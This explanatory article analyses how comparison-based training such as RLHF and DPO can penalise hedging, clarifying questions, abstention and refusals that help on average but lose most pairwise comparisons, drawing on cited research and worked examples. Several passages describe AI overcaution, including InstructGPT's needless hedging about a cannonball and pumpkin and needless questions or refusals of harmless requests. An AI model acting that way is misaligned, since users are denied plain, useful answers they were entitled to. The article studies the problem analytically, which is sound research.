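# Desirable AI behaviors that win on average but lose most pairwise comparisons

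## How can a behavior be better on average and still lose most comparisons?

Developers train many AI models partly on records of which of two answers a judge, either a person or another model, preferred. Such a record counts wins, so it can undervalue a behavior that makes answers slightly worse in most cases and much better in a few. Flagging doubt, asking a question before acting, admitting ignorance and declining a risky request can each improve a model's answers on average while losing most comparisons.

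Suppose a model adds a warning to its answers in 100 cases. In 90 of them, the reader loses 1 unit of value, say in reading time. In the other 10, the reader gains 50 units. The losses total 90 units and the gains total 500, so the warning's average value, the mean benefit per case counting the size of each gain and loss, is +4.1 units. Now suppose a judge who knows how each case turned out compares each answer with the same answer without the warning and picks the better one. The judge prefers the answer with the warning in 10 of the 100 cases, so the warning's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, is 10%.

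### How models learn from comparisons

Comparison training uses records of which of two answers a judge preferred. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred, with the option of calling the two equally good. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

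Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Nathan Lambert treats their recipe as the standard one in his online textbook, the RLHF Book. First, people write example answers, which the language model learns to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a judge ranks them. The developers use pairs of ranked answers to train a reward model, which predicts judges' preferences and gives each answer a score. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

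The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a warning wins 10% of the time against the plain answer, the best fit puts its score 2.2 below the plain answer's.

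Developers rarely train a language model to maximize the score alone. Lambert, in *Regularization*, describes what can happen when they do, including nonsensical text, repetition, and sudden switches of language. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. A weight, usually written β, sets the penalty's strength. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives the warning half the time and β is 1, the trained model gives it 10% of the time. If β is 0.5, it gives the warning about 1% of the time. A stronger penalty preserves more of the warnings, but training always makes them less frequent, and in this example each lost warning leaves the reader 4.1 units worse off on average.

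Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Training turns scores into changed probabilities, so developers can infer an answer's score from how much its probability has changed relative to the starting model. They put this implied score into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model directly until the recorded choices become likely. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes this as collapsing the reward-model step and the reinforcement-learning step into one. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant, and that DPO gives every pair equal weight. A pair in which the warning saved 50 units therefore counts no more than a pair in which it lost 1.

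### Four behaviors with this shape

The table gives an invented case for each of the four behaviors.

| Behavior | Everyday case | Usual small cost | Rare large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer: an answer that comes with an expression of doubt | A traveler asks whether a passport with four months left is enough for a trip. The model says yes, but adds that it is unsure and that the consulate can confirm. | The answer was right, and the traveler spends ten minutes checking. | The answer was wrong, and the traveler renews the passport in time. |
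| Clarifying question | A user tells the model to delete the old files in a folder. The model asks what counts as old. | The model would have guessed right, and the user types one more line. | The guess would have erased files that the user needed. |
| Abstention: declining to answer because the model does not know | A tenant asks how long the local court allows for an appeal against eviction. The model says that it does not know. | The model's best guess was right, and the tenant has to look elsewhere. | The guess was wrong, and the tenant would have missed the deadline. |
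| Safety refusal: declining to answer because the answer could do harm | Someone asks for the home address of a named private person. The model declines. | The user wanted to send a wedding invitation. | The user was a stalker. |

When the model answers, it cannot distinguish common cases from rare ones. The refusal also differs from the others because it leaves the user worse off and benefits a third person who has no part in the comparison.

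### Three reasons for losing

A behavior that is good on average can lose a comparison because the result doesn't show how large the gain is, the benefit comes after the judgment, or the judge dislikes the behavior even when it is right. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Comparisons can favor the behavior that is worse on average simply because they leave out the size of each difference. The judge in the warning example knew every outcome, had no bias and made no errors, but the warning still lost 90 of 100 comparisons. The judge's choices were ordinal feedback, which records which answer was better but not how much better. If the warning saved 5,000 units in each of the 10 cases instead of 50, its average value would be +499.1. If it saved only 5, its average value would be −0.4 and readers would be better off without it. Either way, it would still lose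 90 comparisons and win 10, and the reward model would learn the same score gap.

Cardinal feedback would distinguish these situations, because it records how much better one answer was on a scale whose units can be added. Ordinary rating scales don't have such units. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observe that an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1, and they instead ask people how much money an improvement would be worth. Many developers do collect some information about how strong a preference is. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes forms where judges mark one answer as slightly or much better on a five- or eight-point scale. But he reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone discards this information for training and keeps only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

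Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. The first model wins one prompt by 100 units because it avoids a dangerous medical error. The second wins the other two by 0.2 units each, on spelling and style, so it wins most of the comparisons even though the first model is better on average. They prove that no training method restricted to ordinal feedback can pick the best model in every such situation, however many comparisons it has.

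Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion even when assuming unlimited comparisons, free of noise and bias. In one of their examples, a model must use a single strategy for three queries. One candidate comes first on two queries and last on the third. A rival comes second on all three but has the highest total value, because it gains more on the third query than it gives up on the other two. They call such strategies robust and write that these "often lose when examining a single query at a time."

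Their practical case is backtracking, in which a model rechecks its own reasoning for mistakes. When they examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning on logic and mathematics problems, the vast majority of its backtracks served no purpose. They then took 50 questions and, for each, two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the judge, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers were always correct, the test covered only problems that a direct answer could solve, which correspond to the 90 cases in which the warning was needless. The test clearly shows the small disadvantage of backtracking, but they infer its rare large benefit separately, from the success of reasoning models that backtrack a great deal.

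The argument also depends on the 10 important cases looking like the other 90. If the prompt showed which cases were important, comparison training could teach the model to warn only in those, which would be better still, at +5 per case. Often the prompt doesn't show this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects which answer is better but is not visible to the reward model. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, and the poorer students lose information they badly need. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their average win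 rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

*ResponseRank* (2025), however, suggests that common RLHF methods may pick up some preference strength indirectly, since they would otherwise hardly work as well as they do. Judges' inconsistency may convey some of it, because people waver more when two answers are close. If a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true values as scores, the judge rejects the warning only 73% of the time when it is worse by 1 unit, and the warning's overall win rate rises from 10% to 34%. If the stakes were a tenth as large, 0.1 and 5, the judge would choose almost at random when the warning was slightly worse, and the warning would win 53% of comparisons.

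Wavering can rescue a good behavior if judges waver a great deal over small costs, but they may not do so reliably. Whitfill and Slocum point out that judges will reject an obvious spelling mistake almost as consistently as dangerous medical advice. They add that real datasets usually hold only one judgment per pair, so wavering can't be measured directly. Zhao and colleagues object that developers mostly cannot verify how noise in judgments relates to strength of preference. A needless warning is easy to spot, so it is more like the spelling mistake than a close call.

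The second cause is that the benefit comes after the judgment. A judge who compares two answers before anything has happened can see the warning's drawback on the page but has to imagine its benefit. A judge who estimated the odds correctly would value the warning at +4.1 every time and choose it in all 100 comparisons, while a judge who counted only what was on the page would never choose it. Showing the second judge the outcomes would raise the win rate from 0 to 10%, and it would stay at 10% until someone also recorded the size of the gains.

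Judges often lack the information they need to compare answers well. The people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a model trained by Ouyang and colleagues, could not see the setting in which an answer would be used. Early in the project they also marked answers as "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the label because it required too much speculation about later use. Judges of conversations face the same problem. Developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt, as Lambert notes, so someone judging a clarifying question may never see the better answer it would have led to.

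The third cause is the judge's taste. Some judges may read a hedge as weakness or a refusal as a lecture, and mark it down even in the 10 cases where it helps. Seeing outcomes or using a finer scale would not fully fix this, because a judge who dislikes the behavior will also understate its value. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the known biases in preference data. Taste can also favor caution. Ouyang and colleagues told their judges to reward epistemic humility (candor about the limits of one's knowledge), and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much.

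### When the behavior deserves to lose

Caution can make an answer much worse. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed unknowns such as the ball's weight and its distance from the pumpkin. The pumpkin would very likely explode. A judge who prefers that short answer is right, and recording the size of the preference or the outcome of each answer would not change that.

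None of the four behaviors is good in every situation. If the warning saves 50 units when it helps and loses 1 when it doesn't, it improves the average only if it helps in more than about 2% of cases. If it helped in 1 case out of 100, its average value would be −0.49. Asking a needless question about a clear request or refusing a harmless one also makes the average worse. A low win rate is therefore not evidence that a behavior is good on average. The warning that saves 50 units and the one that saves 5 both win 10% of their comparisons, but only the first is worth keeping.

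## What does a model learn from a record of which answer won?

The way developers fit a reward model's scores prevents the model from distinguishing the warning that saves 50 units from the one that saves 5, even with more comparisons.

### From a 10% win rate to a missing warning

Write d for the warning's score minus the plain answer's score. The 100 cases look alike to the reward model, so a single d has to serve for all of them. During fitting, every recorded comparison pushes d up or down. If P is the chance of a win that the current d implies under the Bradley-Terry model, a win pushes d up by 1 − P and a loss pushes it down by P. The pushes balance when

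10 × (1 − P) = 90 × P

which gives P = 0.1 and d = ln(1/9), or about −2.2. No push can be larger than 1, whatever the warning saved.

Reinforcement learning then turns the score gap into behavior. Applied to two answers, the general solution that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out for training with a penalty of weight β gives

odds of a warning after training = odds before training × (1/9)^(1/β)

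If the starting model is equally likely to warn or not and β = 1, the trained model warns exactly as often as warnings win. Because the cases look alike, those warnings fall at random, and on average only 1 of the 10 important cases gets one. A model that warns more often before training also warns more often afterward, for the same β. If it starts by warning in 90% of cases, training reduces that to 50% at β = 1 and to 10% at β = 0.5.

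The warning rate falls less when the judge wavers. The wavering judge described earlier, who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the true values as scores, prefers the warning in about 34% of comparisons. The fitted gap shrinks from −2.2 to −0.65 but stays negative. The table shows how often the model warns after training if it started out warning half the time. The last column shows what that rate would be if the score gap equaled the warning's average value of +4.1.

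| Penalty weight β | Reliable judge (10% win rate) | Wavering judge (34% win rate) | Score gap of +4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 89% |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 21% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 0.14% | over 99.99% |

Even with the wavering judge, a win counts once, however large the gain. The 10 important cases can add at most 10 percentage points to the win rate, and a gain of 50 units already adds all 10. Raising the gain to 5,000 leaves the win rate at 34%. The warning would win a majority only if a needless one made the answer worse by less than about 0.22 units, so whether it wins depends almost entirely on the size of that small harm.

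A good warning and a bad one can even have the same win rate. If the warning saves 5 units instead of 50, and a needless one loses 0.996 units instead of 1, the wavering judge still prefers it in 34.2% of comparisons, but its average value is now −0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, win rates reveal average value only if a judge's chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the difference in value. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so beyond a certain point a larger gain barely changes that chance.

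The problem would be solved if each unit of difference between two answers moved a judge's chance of choosing one by the same amount, say half a percentage point. This judge would pick a needless warning 49.5% of the time and a needed one 75% of the time, for an overall win rate of 52%. If the warning saved only 5 units, the win rate would drop to 49.8%, and most choices would correctly go against it. But this judge would have to choose almost at random when a warning was merely a nuisance, whereas real judges spot nuisances easily.

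### Scores follow the Borda count

The same arithmetic applies to any number of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, or average win rate (Theorem 3.1). The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its recorded win rate, and raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate. They trace the equality to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

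With only two answers, the Borda count is the win rate. With more, it also depends on which other answers developers include in the comparisons. Suppose the model also produces nine clumsy warnings, each of which loses 2 units when needless and saves 20 when needed. A judge who knows the outcomes prefers the good warning to every clumsy one in all 100 cases, and prefers the plain answer to every clumsy one in 90. Across their ten opponents each, the good warning wins an average of 91% of comparisons and the plain answer 90%. The good warning gets the higher score, although it loses 90 of 100 direct comparisons with the plain answer. With seven clumsy warnings instead of nine, the plain answer would have scored higher.

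This rescue depends on which other answers happen to be in the mix. A warning that saved only 5 units would get the same lift from nine clumsy warnings that saved 4, even though it would leave readers worse off. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of copies can change the scores of the other answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, which makes the scores depend less on the mix but adds no information about the size of gains.

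Borda counts and average values sometimes agree. Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers the case where hidden context makes each answer's value vary independently around its own average, with the same spread and shape for every answer. These variations cancel out, so the answer with the higher average wins more than half the time. The warning doesn't meet this condition, because its value is 5.1 units below its average in 90 cases and 45.9 above it in 10, while the plain answer's value is constant.

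Their Theorem 3.4 shows that, even with unlimited data, no fixed method of turning comparisons into scores ranks answers correctly by average value in every situation. Whitfill and Slocum prove a corresponding impossibility theorem for choosing between whole models.

According to Proposition 3.5, the Borda count replaces an answer's value in each case with its percentile among the available answers, then averages the percentiles. This discards information about the size of the value, so a warning that is the best available answer gets the top percentile whether it saves 50 units or 5,000. If values are roughly normally distributed, a difference in value changes the percentile a lot near the middle but hardly at all at the extremes.

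Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's average value therefore equaled its number, so option 1 was the best on average. But standard training produced scores that followed the Borda count, which ranks option 1 level with option 0.45.

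### Hidden facts about people and about judges

In their Pell Grant example, the hidden fact is the user's family income. They suggest that 80% of the college-admissions chatbot's users might come from high-income families. Suppose reading about the grant has a value of −1 for each of these users and +50 for each of the others. Including the information then has an average value of +9.2 but wins only 20% of comparisons. If a model starts out including it in half of its answers, training with β = 0.5 reduces that share to about 6%.

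The arithmetic for the grant is the same as for the passport warning, but the reason for favoring the average is different. A traveler who asks about a passport does not know whether the model's answer is wrong, so every traveler has an expected benefit from the warning. A well-off student never gains from reading about the grant. Favoring the average in that case places a small burden on one group to give another a large benefit, so it requires a judgment about fairness as well as a calculation.

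Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. This makes an answer that most people reject lose even more often in the training data. If 20% of students prefer the answer with the grant information and developers keep the majority vote of five random students, that answer wins about 6% of the recorded comparisons.

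The hidden fact can also be the standard that a judge applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness choices did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both, without a record of which standard applied, did so in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, however, the combined model picked the more helpful answer 68% of the time, while the harmlessness-only model did no better than chance.

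This experiment shows that pooling comparisons judged by different standards can leave a harmful answer ranked highest, but it does not isolate the effect of discarding how much better one answer was than the other. A judge looking for helpfulness may strongly prefer the harmful answer, and the data don't measure how much is at stake on either side.

### When the warning survives

The failure can happen only if context is missing from the reward model's input or the model is too limited to use the context it has. A prompt that reveals the important cases removes the first condition.

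Most prompts only partly indicate whether the warning will help. Suppose a reward model can sort prompts into groups, and p is the share of cases in a group in which the warning helps. As before, the warning raises the group's average value only if p exceeds about 2%. But it gets the higher score only if p exceeds 50% with a reliable judge, or about 32% with the wavering judge. Comparison training therefore suppresses useful warnings wherever p lies between about 2% and the judge's threshold.

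Training may not favor the warning even when a detail in the prompt helps predict which cases are important. If the detail marks 20 of the 100 cases, including all 10 important ones, the warning wins exactly half of the marked comparisons. Training would not favor it there, although each warning in the marked group is worth 24.5 units on average. If the detail marked only 15 cases, still including the 10 important ones, the warning would win two thirds of them and training would favor it.

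Even a perfect clue is of little use to a reward model that cannot use it. In an extreme case, a reward model with a single adjustable number for "contains a warning" would have to give the same gap to every prompt, and the best fit would again be −2.2. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer can give the lower score to an answer that every judge prefers, because getting that pair wrong improves the fit on more numerous comparisons. Later work extended the result to richer reward models. Large neural networks have far more room for exceptions, so this limit probably matters most for clues that are rare or subtle.

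### Would another rule do better with the same data?

Since standard training amounts to a voting rule, researchers have looked for better rules. The leading alternative is Nash learning from human feedback. Developers train a model to predict which of any two answers would win, without scoring either one. They then treat training as a game between two language models, each trained to give answers that beat the other's. The solution is a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

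Nash learning has a clear advantage when preferences are circular. If two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can match the choices. Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that the method's inventors value it partly for this more varied output. Voting theorists call the unpenalized version maximal lotteries.

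*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by how much average value they can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means the trained model may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average.

The bounds assume that every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each judge, and that each judge chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values. They also assume that all judges are equally consistent, with consistency written as k. A judge with a high k rarely picks the answer they value less, even when the difference is small. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and lets the number of judges grow without limit. The table gives the bounds for large k.

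| Method | No limit on how far training moves the model | Training must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per judge | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most a multiple of k² | Can grow exponentially with k, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)), or 1.08 when k is 1, about 2.5 when k is 5, and 5 when k is 10. No rule can guarantee a smaller bound from one comparison per judge. The case behind this limit resembles the warning. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers every other answer to the special one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that judges split evenly on every pair of answers. The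 special answer is then far better on average, but the record of wins does not distinguish it from the others.

The guarantee for Nash learning does not ensure that the model gives the warning either. When the warning is needed, it is worth 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the plain answer is worth 0. In the other cases, the plain answer is worth 0.02 and the warning 0. The wavering judge then corresponds to k = 50. The warning's average value is 0.1 and the plain answer's is 0.018, so choosing the plain answer lowers the average value by a factor of 5.6, which is within the factor of 25 that the bound allows. For a judge who never errs, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

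With only two answers, the Borda count, Nash learning and the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by a majority, all pick the plain answer, so switching between them cannot help. The record contains only one number, the warning's 10% win rate. If a rule treated both answers alike and chose the warning at 10%, it would also have to choose the plain answer when the plain answer won 10%. It would reward every answer that judges usually reject, including those with spelling mistakes and false claims. A penalty can preserve some warnings under any of these three rules, but only by keeping the model near its starting point.

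A rule could instead give each side a share of the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group of judges influence in proportion to its size. Under that rule, about 10% of answers, chosen at random, would keep the warning, so it would be missing from about nine of the ten important cases.

With more than two answers, the rules can select different ones, and the rule with the better guarantee does not always select the better answer. When the comparisons include the nine clumsy warnings, RLHF without a penalty selects the good warning, which has the highest average value. Nash learning selects the plain answer because it beats each of the others in 90% of direct comparisons.

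The exponential loss under RLHF comes from a different mistake. In the example Gölz and colleagues construct, most people like answer C best, get a little value from A and none from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Most comparisons set A or B against C. The majority picks C almost every time in both pairings, so its mild liking for A barely affects the scores, and the minority's choices lift B's score above A's. If the starting model rarely gives C and can't change much, training moves it toward B, which almost nobody wants. Counting wins can give an intense minority too much weight as well as ignore one.

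Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this loss depends on a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. Without the mismatch, and with the scores held within fixed limits, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a lay summary, they describe the resulting model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The bound is weaker than that description suggests, because distortion proportional to k can be large when judges are consistent.

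Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) finds that the equivalence failed for nearly half of the pairs measured, often because the starting model favored the rejected answer too strongly. The RLHF bounds may therefore not describe DPO in practice. DPO still learns from the same wins and losses, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that it has the same problem as RLHF in combining different people's preferences.

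Changing the form of the question can also reverse the result for bad reasons. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when judges choose from four answers, one by GPT-3.5 and three by GPT-4. Even if a large majority prefers GPT-4's answers, the reward model can score GPT-3.5 higher because the majority's votes split three ways. The same kind of split could put the warning first. If a judge picks from one answer with a warning and ten nearly identical plain ones, the warning wins 10% of the time and each plain answer 9%. A harmful warning that won 10% of the time would benefit just as much.

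More information about people helps more reliably than a new rule. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended Nash learning to systems that know which groups a user belongs to. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice was 1.08 times as good as their method's result and 1.28 times as good as ordinary Nash learning's. They also proved that the worst-case bound does not improve when the groups carry no information about preferences.

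Collecting several comparisons from the same judge can help in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the types of people in the population. That could reveal the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. It would help less with the passport warning, because the same traveler may be in an ordinary case today and an important one next year.

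### The case for counting wins

Some researchers think win rate is the right target. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which measures of a model's quality rest on comparison data alone. They require that the measure rise with the chance of winning for a single prompt and pair of answers, and that it weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures meeting both requirements are averages of some increasing function of the chance of winning, which include the plain win rate.

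Their proof is consistent with the theorems on average value. Someone who has only a record of wins and adds no assumptions can measure win rate but not average value. But this is a limit of the data, and the traveler with the expiring passport still has something at stake that the record doesn't show.

One measure in their wider family can recover it. The log-odds of winning, averaged over prompts, give the warning its true value of +4.1 if the prompt shows which cases are important and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody could measure this in practice, because a gain of 50 units means that the judge rejects the warning about once in 5 × 10^21 comparisons. If the prompts all look alike, every measure in the family ranks the warning below the plain answer.

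In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that a good method should find the majority winner, the answer that beats every other in direct comparisons. By this standard, a model that drops the warning has succeeded. They ask why RLHF works well even though the Borda count can miss that winner. They attribute this to developers usually collecting only one judgment per pair, and prove that RLHF then ranks the majority winner first if one exists. For pairs with several judgments, they recommend keeping only the majority's choice, which turns RLHF into the Copeland rule.

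They also argue that always giving the answer 60% of people prefer ignores the 40% who prefer another, so they suggest giving the two answers in a 60–40 ratio. This is a reasonable compromise between tastes, but it doesn't suit the warning well, because the 10% of cases in which the warning wins do not come from a group that wants to see it now and then.

The majority standard is strongest where people want different things and have no common scale for comparing their gains. The Borda count also has merit because, as Halpern and colleagues note, it favors broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics object that this rewards blandness.

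Counting wins also protects against extreme claims. Suppose a useless warning does 1 unit of harm in each of 100 cases, but the judge in one case reports a benefit of 1,000 units. The average reported value would be about +9, while the win rate would be 1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard the Pell Grant result as a failure, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

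Win counts can be manipulated, since under the Borda count a judge can sometimes gain by misreporting which answer is better. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one judge chosen at random. In the Pell Grant case, that rule would give students the information about a fifth of the time, whether or not they needed it.

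## Do judges mark down answers that admit uncertainty?

In most experiments, reward models and AI judges mark down hedged answers, often by more than the hedge deserves. People seem to do the same, but there is less evidence about them and the penalty looks smaller.

Judges are right to mark down some answers that admit uncertainty. If a judge knows an answer is correct, they should rank the plain version higher, because a hedge leads the reader to check something that was right. But when the answer is wrong, a hedge gives the reader a chance to catch the mistake, so a judge who prefers the same answer stated plainly has made an error.

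### What a hedge is worth to the reader

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game to measure how people respond to hedges. Players saw a hard question about a capital city and the opening words of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and about as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

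In later versions, new players saw full answers and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. They gained 1 point for relying on a correct answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking the answer up. When the AI hedged its wrong answers and sounded confident about its correct ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. They did so only 66% of the time in rounds where it hedged a correct answer, and 76% in rounds where it sounded confident about a wrong one.

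The needless hedges did no lasting harm. Once the wording matched the answers again, players who had seen needless hedges recovered to 98%, while players who had seen false confidence reached only 86%. False confidence also made players slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. A judge who compares two answers to a single question cannot see this later damage and so misses a benefit of hedging.

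The game's scoring makes hedges look less useful than they often are. A hedge that prompts the player to look something up saves 1 point if the answer was wrong and loses 1 point if it was right, so it helps on average only when the answer is wrong more than half the time. For a warning that saves 50 units at the expense of 1, the answer had to be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Hedges also have to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but cannot see what it picks. When people saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements. When every message also described the chosen piece precisely, and messages about wrong placements expressed doubt, they accepted 36% of wrong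 placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones.

The researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged only those, so that result shows how much well-placed hedges help without measuring the harm from needless ones. In another condition, they added hedges where the model's uncertainty was high. That uncertainty distinguished wrong placements from right ones only slightly better than chance, and the hedges made people more doubtful without improving their decisions.

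*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found a similar result with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, half of which came with a wrong AI answer. Some participants saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, others saw its uncertainty about each reasoning step or each word, and a control group saw none. The control group agreed with wrong answers 52% of the time, and the other groups 52% to 57%. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, and marking uncertain words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The researchers suggest that the model's uncertainty estimates may have been too confident to help.

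Those participants saw scores and colors instead of hedged sentences, and wording may matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

### What people's choices show

Zhou and colleagues examined four public sets of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, judges chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically confident ones. They also chose emphatically confident texts less often than plain ones, so the data show a bias against doubt but not a bias in favor of emphasis.

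These choices don't isolate the judges' reaction to hedging, because the hedged and plain texts also differed in content. Hedged answers can also be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confident ones. A judge who cannot check an answer therefore has some reason to count a hedge against it.

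The penalty was much larger in the reward model trained on these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with answers worded in about 30 ways. Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, confident wording 0.82 and doubtful wording −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful wording means that the plain answer should win more than 99% of comparisons, while a 9% difference in judges' choices corresponds to a gap of less than half a point. Some of this discrepancy may come from the test, since one-line trivia answers are unlike most of the training texts.

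The language models' own wording changed in the same direction. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and the version trained to imitate example answers expressed doubt more often than confidence, while the version with RLHF expressed confidence more often. The Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the original and chat versions, although the chat versions had gone through imitation training as well as RLHF.

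Other evidence on people is mixed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that users prefer more certain responses, but also cites work in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges who were asked to identify correct answers based their verdicts on correctness and were not swayed by hedges. This result doesn't show which answer they would choose if asked for the better one.

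### AI judges penalize the wording itself

AI judges did much worse on the same task. The researchers took answers to factual questions, added expressions of doubt or confidence without changing the content, and gave each judge a reference answer to check against. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 48% when they were hedged. The larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 95% to 92%. In a separate test with pairs of answers, hedging a stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's.

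This is good evidence of taste, the third cause, because the judge could check the answer against the reference without waiting for a later outcome. A judge may reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but this judge was asked whether the answer was correct, and hedging doesn't change that.

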